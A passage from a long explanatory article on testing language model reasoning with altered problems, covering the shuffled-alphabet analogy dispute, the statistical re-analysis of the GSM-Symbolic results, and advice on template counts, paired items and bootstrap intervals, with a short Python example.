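They conclude that familiar content helps models reason even when the models don't copy remembered answers. That is plausible, but the detailed results are mixed. For OLMo 3 7B Think, they could look up how often each name occurred in the training text, and documents with more common names did not show a larger drop. They also tested three models on 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. Changing only the names lowered OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while changing only the numbers and dates made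 little difference. Qwen3.5 35B showed roughly the reverse, losing 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. Invented names such as "Tarvien Molquesp" may simply be harder to keep track of. Testing people on the same pairs of documents would help to settle this.

Plausible values and clear instructions make models less likely to flag an altered fact as a misprint, but they don't remove the problem. OLMo 3 7B Think was asked how many years passed between 1938 and 1949 in an invented country's history. Nothing about 1949 is odd, and the prompt told the model to use only the document. Its reasoning still included the comment "That might be a typo" about 1949 before it reached the correct answer of 11.

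An altered contract usually keeps most of its original text, so another experiment, with partly fictitious documents, is relevant. Accuracy fell as Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the real details with invented ones. For six of seven models, it was lowest when between half and four fifths of the details were invented, then rose by less than a point when all of them were. The rise is too small to prove much, but it fits the idea that a mixture of familiar and altered facts is especially difficult for models.

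### Hard and easy questions from one template

Two questions from the same template can have identical steps and similar numbers, but one can still be harder for a particular model. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) built a method that searches for the harder questions. They used 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic, EngTrace and the financial problem set FinChain.

Their measure of difficulty compares the model's internal state on a new question with its state on questions it got right. For each template, they collect 200 correctly answered variants. For each answer, they average the numbers in one of the model's internal layers over the words it wrote, which gives a vector *H*. If the correct answers have mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, the difficulty of a new question is

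*D* = (*H* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*H* − *μ*)

A large *D* means the model's response is unlike its correct ones. About 80 percent of the time, a GSM-Symbolic question that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong had a higher *D* than one it got right.

The search starts from one version of a problem and changes a single name or number at a time. It keeps the sixteen versions with the highest scores and repeats this for fifteen rounds. By the sixth round, Llama 3.1 8B got none of the versions it kept right on the median template.

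Mondorf and colleagues then compared accuracy on all the questions the search had tried with accuracy on the original school problems. Llama 3.2 3B dropped by 17.6 points, compared with 9.7 on the same number of randomly chosen variants. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0 and 2.2 points. But Llama 3.1 70B lost only 2.3 points even under the search. These models all date from 2024.

A tester who samples a few variants at random can therefore miss real weaknesses. If a model fails on one balance in ten, five random balances will all miss the problem 59 percent of the time. But random sampling gives a fair estimate of average accuracy, which is needed to measure the variant gap. Variants found by a search would distort the gap, because the search selects questions that the model handles badly. Even a model that had never seen the originals would do worse on these variants. Mondorf and colleagues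 say the drops suggest reliance on superficial cues and possibly contamination, but the selection alone could produce much of the effect. To separate the effect of selection from these other causes, a tester would have to search equally hard for difficult base items.

The original question may also be unusually easy. Two percent of $600 is easier to calculate than 2 percent of $1,850, so if one published question is compared with a random set of variants, the numbers differ as well as the rule. The program for the card test avoids this by putting the same balance into both clauses.

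### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Letter-string analogies are puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* becomes *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of puzzle. They concluded that the model had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

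The puzzles depend on the alphabet, which appears very often in training data, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled it. Their alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t n* and ends *p d i c s e*. Changing *b f z t* to *b f z n* replaces the last letter with the next one in this order, so *p d i c* should become *p d i s*. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would answer *p d i d*. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most of the altered puzzles.

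Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found the same pattern in three GPT models in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they gave puzzles to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some alphabets had between two and twenty letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75 percent right overall, and their accuracy hardly varied with the alphabet. GPT-4 got 45 percent, and all three models did much worse on the altered alphabets, especially the symbols. People and models all did badly on the most complicated puzzles, where people got 26 percent and GPT-4 got 20 percent.

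Lewis and Mitchell also checked comprehension by asking the models to name the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 97 percent of the time, so it had apparently understood the new letter order.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered puzzles also require counting. They argued that a model can recall each letter's position in the ordinary alphabet but has to count to find it in a shuffled one, and language models were known to count badly. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in a made-up alphabet, it answered correctly only 10.8 percent of the time.

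They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, it wrote code that converted letters into positions, found the pattern in the numbers and converted the answer back. It solved about as many puzzles as people did. When they told it not to run code, its accuracy was 22.5 percent, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4's 21.7 percent, so the code explains the improvement. Reasoning step by step without code helped only a little. In the 2024 preprint of the reply, Webb and colleagues report similar results with a new alphabet, which makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the published puzzles.

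Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, arguing that solving these puzzles requires knowing only what comes next in the list, not that *b* is the sixth letter. They added that turning letters into numbers defeats the purpose of the puzzles, which Hofstadter meant to be free of arithmetic.

The two checks on GPT-4 test different skills, so their results need not conflict. Solving the puzzle requires noticing that *n* follows *t* and then finding the letter that follows *c*. Lewis and Mitchell's check covers finding the next letter. Webb and colleagues' check, which GPT-4 usually failed, is closer to noticing how two given letters are related. Because a model can pass a comprehension check and still lack a skill that the variant requires, testers should check each required skill separately.

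Lewis and Mitchell showed that the GPT models' success depended on the ordinary alphabet in a way that people's did not. Their result does not rule out that the models could reason by analogy, and the experiment with code is good evidence that they could. The program took each letter's position from the supplied alphabet, so its answers count as reasoning, like the base-seven sum worked out through base ten. GPT-4 had probably memorised the order of the letters rather than the solutions to the puzzles.

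Counting does not explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results, though. They also tested grids of digits with one missing entry to fill in, and moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right to random positions. GPT-4 fell from 81 to 48 percent, although it could say where the gap was in all nine cases they checked. People went from 72 to 77 percent. The model's change was about 39 points worse than people's, and this test involved no shuffled alphabet. A human baseline is mainly useful for this comparison, which shows whether the variant is harder for people too. It can't show that, apart from memory, the variant is as hard for a model as the original. A system trained to continue text may find a gap in the middle harder than one at the end for reasons that have little to do with memory.

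Results differ for newer models. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles from the reply. Half the puzzles involve neighbouring letters, and half involve letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters (%) | Two places apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
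| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in the earlier study got 51.5 percent on the puzzles with letters two places apart, so most of these models score higher than people did. The puzzles use a single shuffled alphabet that has been public since 2023, so it may have been in some models' training data. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so we can't tell whether the shuffling caused GLM-5.3's low score.

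Ambiguity may account for part of the remaining failures. In one puzzle, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Applied to *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*, which the grader marks wrong. Webb and colleagues found that 38 percent of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39 percent that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people's errors. In the preprint, ten puzzles asked for an out-of-place letter to be corrected, with letters two places apart. All of GPT-4's answers to these were marked wrong, and all followed a valid alternative rule. On puzzles of that kind, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 7 percent. GPT-5.4 got nearly all of them right, so the intended rule can be found,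 but a score of 3 percent may be due as much to the puzzles' ambiguity as to the model's limitations.

### People reason worse about unbelievable things too

The people in the alphabet studies coped well with the change partly because nobody has strong beliefs about which letter should follow *t*, whereas people do have strong beliefs about real-world rules. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models on logic problems whose content either agreed or conflicted with common knowledge.

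In one task, Lampinen and colleagues asked people and language models to judge whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Suppose that all students read and that some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, but many people accept the argument because the conclusion is true. If "write essays" becomes "are professors", the logic is the same, but far fewer people are fooled. The researchers found this bias in people and in every model they tested, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. On much easier problems, such as deciding what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, neither people nor models showed a significant loss of accuracy.

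They also used a well-known puzzle with four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and the solver has to choose the two cards that would test it. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people often choose D and 3. The puzzle is easier when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. The larger models generally did better than people on this puzzle and made different mistakes. People tended to pick the cards named in the rule, while models more often picked a card like F, which the rule doesn't apply to.

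Wu and colleagues suggested that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions when rushed but would manage with enough time. Results from the card puzzle support this only in part. The slowest 15 percent of participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on it, did better than chance with realistic rules but were still close to guessing with arbitrary ones.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that later studies extend the finding for models to other kinds of inference. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2026 competition that penalises language systems for being swayed by believability. The organisers balanced 960 arguments so that valid and invalid ones were equally often believable. They then divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + *CE*), where *CE* measures how much believability affects its answers. A system with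 a *CE* of 0 keeps its full score, and one with a *CE* of 1 has its accuracy divided by about 1.7.

A variant gap alone therefore doesn't distinguish models from people. A careful loan officer might also misread "whichever is lesser", because no sensible bank would write it. To test whether strangeness or memory causes the errors, a tester can add a second rule variant that is new but believable, such as "2.7 percent of the balance or $15, whichever is greater". On a balance of $1,000, the correct payment is $27 and the recall answer is $20. If a model follows this clause but fails on "lesser", the rule's strangeness is probably the main obstacle. If it gives the recall answer to both, memory is the better explanation. People who can already answer the base items should take the same test, with the same text and no time limit, to show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

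## Testing whether a gap is real: the dispute over GSM-Symbolic

A variant can match its original in every respect and still produce a gap by luck. A model that gets 88 of 100 original items right may have been lucky on a few of them, and a lower score on the variants may just be its usual level. The best-known dispute over this problem concerns GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school mathematics problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in October 2024. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the statistics apply to any altered-rule test.

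### The study and its conclusion

The problems came from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only the four basic operations. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each of their 100 templates, with new names and numbers. They gave 25 models the 100 originals and the 5,000 variants, with the same eight worked examples before each problem.

The researchers reported that 22 of the 25 models did worse on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0 to 82.1 percent, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0 to 94.9. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied a good deal between sets of variants. Across 50 sets of 100, each with one variant from each template, Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart.

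A second test added a clause that sounded relevant but was not supposed to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model lost accuracy on these problems. GPT-4o fell from 94.9 percent on the variants without the clause to 63.1 percent with it, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7 to 18.0 percent.

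Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They thought a model matches a problem to similar ones from its training data and imitates the steps. The paper became widely known, and people still cited it in 2026 as a verdict on language models in general.

### How much 100 questions can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that somebody might have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and its score on that larger pool. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, it is

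*SE* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 90 percent on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 84 to 96 percent. Running more variants does not narrow it, because there are still only 100 original questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested their results with a one-sample t-test, which compares a group of scores with a fixed number. Phi-3.5-mini's 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so the standard error of their average was 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points. The gap of 5.9 points is twelve times as large. But the test treats the 88 percent score on the original questions as exact, when it has a standard error of 3.2 points. Combining the two errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives 3.3 points. The gap is only 1.8 times that, below the 1.96 that researchers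 conventionally require for statistical significance.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, soon after the paper appeared. They compared each model's two scores, allowing for the uncertainty in both. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better.

They also found the variation between sets unremarkable. If a model has an 82 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores will vary from set to set with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or 3.8 points. Phi-3.5-mini's scores varied slightly less than that.

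### Why variants of one template are not independent

A tester learns much less from fifty variants of one problem than from fifty different problems, because a model that can't work out the price of a phone call with two rates will probably fail most versions of that question.

A model that recalls nothing can still score higher on the originals than on the variants. For example, it might always solve 80 of the 100 problems, whatever the names and numbers, and have a 50 percent chance on every version of the other 20. Its true accuracy would be 90 percent on both originals and variants, so its true gap would be zero. If the tester uses the same templates again, with 50 variants of each problem, the variant score will be close to 90 percent. But each of the 20 uncertain problems has only one original, which the model gets either right or wrong. About 6 percent of the time, it will get at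 least 14 of those 20 originals right, and the tester will see a gap of about 4 points or more.

Pairing each original with its own variants reduces noise, because problems that the model always solves then contribute none. The tester computes the gap for each template, then divides the standard deviation of those gaps by the square root of the number of templates. For the imaginary model, this gives the following.

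| Templates | Variants of each | Total variants | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.0 |

The same 5,000 variants are far more useful when they come from 500 templates.

Treating the variants as independent also makes a variant score look too precise. If each template has *m* variants, the variance of the average score grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *ρ* measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For the imaginary model, *ρ* is 0.44 and the design effect is about 23, so its 5,000 variants carry about as much information as 220 unrelated questions.

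Real tests show the same problem. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on a test that asks several questions about each passage of text. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each programming task 13 times and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. It recommends adding tasks rather than repetitions to make a test more sensitive.

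### The re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the study on 20 of the 25 models, all of them ones that anyone can download. They analysed the results with a mixed model, which they write as

*Correct* ~ *Variant* + (1 | *Id*)

*Correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Variant* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original problem. The last term gives each template, identified by its *Id*, its own level of difficulty. The formula estimates how much a model's chance of answering correctly changes when a problem is a variant, after allowing for differences in difficulty between templates.

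The estimate is an odds ratio. Phi-3.5-mini's was 0.33, which would lower a 90 percent chance of success (odds of 9 to 1) to about 75 percent (odds of about 3 to 1). Its overall score fell by much less, from 87.0 to 79.4 percent, because it was almost certain to get many of the problems right in any version and almost certain to get others wrong.

To see how much each result depended on the choice of problems, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each template's original and variants together. They fitted the formula to this sample and repeated the whole process 2,000 times. For Phi-3.5-mini, the middle 95 percent of the estimates ran from 0.11 to 0.79. This range excludes 1, which would mean no change, so the drop counts as significant. They had first fitted the formula only once per model, using a textbook approximation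 for the standard errors. They found significant changes in two more models that way, but one of the fits was faulty.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop, and none showed a significant rise. But testing 20 models makes it more likely that at least one drop will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one comparison looked significant in 19 percent of the simulations, although the nominal error rate was 5 percent. A standard correction reduced the 19 percent to 4 percent.

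A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Długosz and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini had the second smallest *p*-value, 0.013. Multiplied by 19, it becomes about 0.25, far above the usual limit of 0.05. Only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0 to 39.7 percent, stayed significant.

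Chance is a poor explanation for the other seven. If no model had a real gap, we would expect about one of the 20 to look significant, but eight did. Nineteen of the 20 also scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. But all the models took the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be a little easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants, whether or not it had memorised anything.

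The rerun also points to an error in the original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues list identical variant scores, down to the standard deviation, for five pairs of a basic model and a version trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 8B scored 61 percent on the original questions and its instruction-trained version scored 74, yet both are listed at 74.6 on the variants. Gemma 7B, a Google model, and its instruction-trained version scored 50 and 33 on the originals, and both are listed at 25.6 on the variants. In the rerun, Llama 3 8B scored 47.4 percent on the variants and Gemma 7B scored 47.7, so somebody probably copied the instruction-trained models' scores into the basic models' rows. That would explain Llama's apparent gain of 14 points and Gemma's apparent loss of 24, which are two of the four significant changes that Ivanova and colleagues found.

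### Larger numbers

The originals contained smaller numbers, which made them easier in at least that respect. Długosz and colleagues collected every whole number written in digits in both sets of problems and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two sets that lie at or below any given value. It was 0.12, so if 60 percent of the numbers in the originals were at or below some value, as few as 48 percent of those in the variants might be. These two sets of problems do differ, but the reported *p*-value, below 0.001, treats every number as a separate observation, although numbers from the same template come from the same range.

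A template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example shows how the difference arose. Someone gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for a child, and the solver has to work out how many bouncy balls bring the toys to a given total. The total is 62 in the original problem, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original, as Ivanova and colleagues noticed.

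Długosz and colleagues measure a problem's number load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The number 10 adds 1 to the load and 100 adds 2, so each extra digit adds about 1.

| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total toys | Answer | Number load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 | 5.14 |
| Variant | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 | 7.38 |

For the original, log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 1.491 + 0.903 + 0.954 + 1.792 = 5.14. For the variant, the sum is 1.851 + 1.672 + 1.477 + 2.377 = 7.38. When given this variant, Mistral 7B Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and responded that the problem must contain an error. Nothing in the response suggests that the model was recalling the original answer, 14.

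Długosz and colleagues then added number load to their formula. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. The toy variant has 2.24 more units than its original, which multiplies the odds by about 0.51. The larger numbers alone would lower a 90 percent chance of a correct answer on the original to 82 percent on the variant.

The table shows the eight models with a significant drop, before the Holm correction.

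| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
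| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Half of the drops are no longer statistically significant, but the odds ratios are more informative than the last column. Larger numbers explain a large part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma 2B's odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, which happened to take it across the significance threshold. Larger numbers explain none of the drop for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

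Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this possibility. They acknowledged that the variants had more three-digit answers, but argued that the models could handle arithmetic of that size. When they checked the calculations that the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B wrote out, 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the variants. At those rates, the chance of getting four calculations in a row right is 95.7 percent on GSM8K and 93.4 percent on the variants, a difference that could account for about 2 of the 8 points this model lost. So they were right that arithmetic could not explain the whole loss, at least for this model, but its effect was not negligible.

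The number load is a crude measure because it leaves out fractions, decimals, numbers written as words, and whether the problem calls for adding or dividing.

### Five prompts and several kinds of failure

To find out why the eight models did worse, Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions to the eight worked examples in the prompt, which changed how the models set out their own answers. The original prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in a standard wording. The second version reworded the solutions, and the third divided each one into sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The fourth asked for a short Python program, which a computer ran to get the answer. The fifth did the same but also used those sections. The table below shows how differently the gap changed across four of the models. Each cell gives the percentage correct on the originals, then on the variants.

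| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | With sections | Program | Program with sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 / 39.7 | 45.0 / 37.0 | 63.0 / 46.0 | 63.0 / 66.6 | 66.0 / 63.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 / 12.0 | 21.0 / 10.9 | 12.0 / 14.5 | 14.0 / 13.4 | 16.0 / 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 / 61.1 | 67.0 / 61.5 | 72.0 / 71.2 | 68.0 / 65.8 | 68.0 / 67.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 / 47.4 | 21.0 / 16.6 | 16.0 / 13.2 | 48.0 / 55.1 | 49.0 / 49.9 |

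The clearest case is Phi-2, whose score on the variants rose from 39.7 to 66.6 percent when a computer did the arithmetic, and the gap disappeared. The model could evidently translate most of the problems into the right operations but was weak at carrying them out. It was also the only model whose drop remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the strongest statistical result in the re-evaluation seems to be mostly about arithmetic.

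Gemma 2B's gap disappeared when the solutions listed the quantities first, so Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of which number belongs to which object. This explanation is less convincing, because the gap closed mostly through a 7-point drop in the model's score on the originals, while its score on the variants rose by only 2.5 points.

They attribute the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral to patterns learned in training, because the drops were significant only with the original prompt and larger numbers did not explain them. This is the closest the re-evaluation comes to Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation. But although Gemma 2 9B's gap was no longer significant with the reworded prompt, it was still 5.5 points, not much smaller than the original 7.9.

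Llama 3 8B had a different problem. Its accuracy on the originals fell from 55 to 21 percent with the reworded prompt and to 16 percent with the sections, and it often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues compare this to people trying to do two tasks at once, since the model had to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem. They present all these explanations as hypotheses. Testing them would require examining the models' internal workings.

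### What each side can fairly claim

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues responded to Ivanova and colleagues. They conceded that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but said that extensive significance testing would add little to their main argument, which is about consistency. They argue that changing the names in a problem should make no difference to a student who understands it. A true reasoner should therefore solve either every version of a problem, including the original, or none of them, but Gemma 2 9B solved some versions and failed others.

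Inconsistency is reasonable to study even without a gap between originals and variants, but it is poor evidence of recall. The imaginary model with 20 shaky problems is inconsistent and has memorised nothing. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people also make slips, but believe these are very rare on sums this simple. They could have tested that belief by giving the same variants to a group of schoolchildren.

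The re-evaluation also has limits. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and none is recent. The re-evaluation also leaves out the four OpenAI models from the original study. Most importantly, a non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect. For Gemma 2 27B Instruct, the odds ratio was 0.58, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.81. With so few templates, the test could not rule out that the variants cut the model's odds of answering correctly to a seventh, or that they nearly doubled them.

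Ivanova and colleagues also tested for a decline shared across models. They used seven models, one from each family so that similar models wouldn't count twice. The *p*-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. Together with the rerun, these results make a modest general drop likely. Larger numbers and weak arithmetic explain some of the drop, and a few memorised problems could explain more, so it doesn't show that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

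### The irrelevant clause, tested again

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on problems with an irrelevant clause, so chance can't explain the drop. The drop is still hard to interpret, because a clause that the researchers considered irrelevant may seem relevant to a solver.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this part with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones and GPT-5.5 to check them. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the score. On the full set, the models' accuracy dropped about as much as in the original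 study. On the 117 problems that passed the check, it dropped by at most 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

This is good evidence that much of the effect came from ambiguity, but it isn't conclusive. The second checker, Claude Opus, approved 36 percent of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 approved 12 percent, so the two often disagreed about what was irrelevant. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either checker's selection, but 117 problems are too few to rule out a small one. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every mistake in the original study. One question asked how many kiwis Oliver had, and the small ones still count.

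### A procedure for the next test

A tester can avoid most of these problems by making a few decisions before running any model.

1. **Fix the number of templates.** Adapting Miller's formula, the number needed is *n* = 7.85*V*/*δ*², where *δ* is the smallest gap worth detecting and *V* is the variance of the gaps for individual templates, estimated from a small trial. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size *δ*, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For the imaginary model with ten variants per template, *V* is 0.055, so detecting a 5-point gap takes 173 templates and a 3-point gap takes 480. With GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates and 50 variants, the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect in this model is 6.3 points, more than the average drop in the rerun.
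2. **Pair the items.** Every variant should belong to a particular base item, with numbers from a range that includes the original values.
3. **Write several variants per template, but not dozens.** Five or ten are usually enough. Any remaining budget should go on new templates.
4. **Resample by template.** The program below computes the gap for each template, then draws whole templates at random to find a 95 percent interval. It expects the same number of variants for each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for paraphrases of a question, and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.
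5. **Correct for the number of models.** The tester should list every model and comparison in advance and apply the Holm correction to all of them, including the ones that turn out to be dull. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does this and also calculates sample sizes.

```python
import random

def gap_interval(base, variants, runs=2000):
    # base[i]: 1 if the model solved original i, otherwise 0
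    # variants[i]: a list of 1s and 0s for the variants of original i
    gaps = [b - sum(v) / len(v) for b, v in zip(base, variants)]
    n = len(gaps)
    means = sorted(sum(random.choices(gaps, k=n)) / n
                   for _ in range(runs))
    low, high = means[int(0.025 * runs)], means[int(0.975 * runs)]
    return sum(gaps) / n, low, high
```

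## What other altered-problem tests in mathematics and logic have found

GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in published school problems, so critics could argue that the new versions were harder. Other researchers have written new problems from scratch or made deeper changes, including small edits that make the usual method of solution wrong. Most of their results come from models of 2024 or earlier and are now out of date, but the test designs are still useful, and a few of the tests have results for current models.

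### New questions of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24. The problem asks for the selling price per share, which is $44.

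The researchers took unusual care to make the new problems as difficult as those in GSM8K. A second group of people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in fifteen minutes. Two models trained only on text from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

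Because the new problems closely match the old ones in difficulty, a lower score on the new problems is good evidence that a model had seen the old ones. The largest drops were 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The models most likely to generate GSM8K's text word for word also tended to have the largest drops. But the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2024 lost little or nothing.

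The leading companies may have removed GSM8K from their training data more carefully, or their models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, a model without a gap may still have memorised the test. A gap also doesn't mean that a model can't reason, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

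Because its questions are new, GSM1k has no recall answers to count, a limit it shares with invented instruments.

### New numbers and names

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) turned 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a public set of high-school competition problems, into short programs that generate new versions. One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of SIXTEEN are not next to each other. For any word of *n* letters with two E's, the answer is (*n* − 2)/*n*, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three versions with new letters.

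The reported "reasoning gaps" of 58 to 80 percent look very large partly because of how they are calculated. Each gap is the percentage of the original problems a model solved that it then got wrong in at least one of three new versions. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals (26.0 percent of the full set), and it solved 541 of those (10.8 percent of the full set) in all three new versions too. Its score fell by 15 percentage points, which is 58 percent of its original score.

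Under this rule, even a model that has memorised nothing can have a large gap. If it has an 80 percent chance of solving any version of any problem, it will solve all four versions of only 41 percent of the problems, for a gap of 49 percent. With a single new version, its gap would be 20 percent. But the real gaps were almost as large with one new version as with three. The models tended to solve all the new versions of a problem or none, so random slips can't explain most of the loss.

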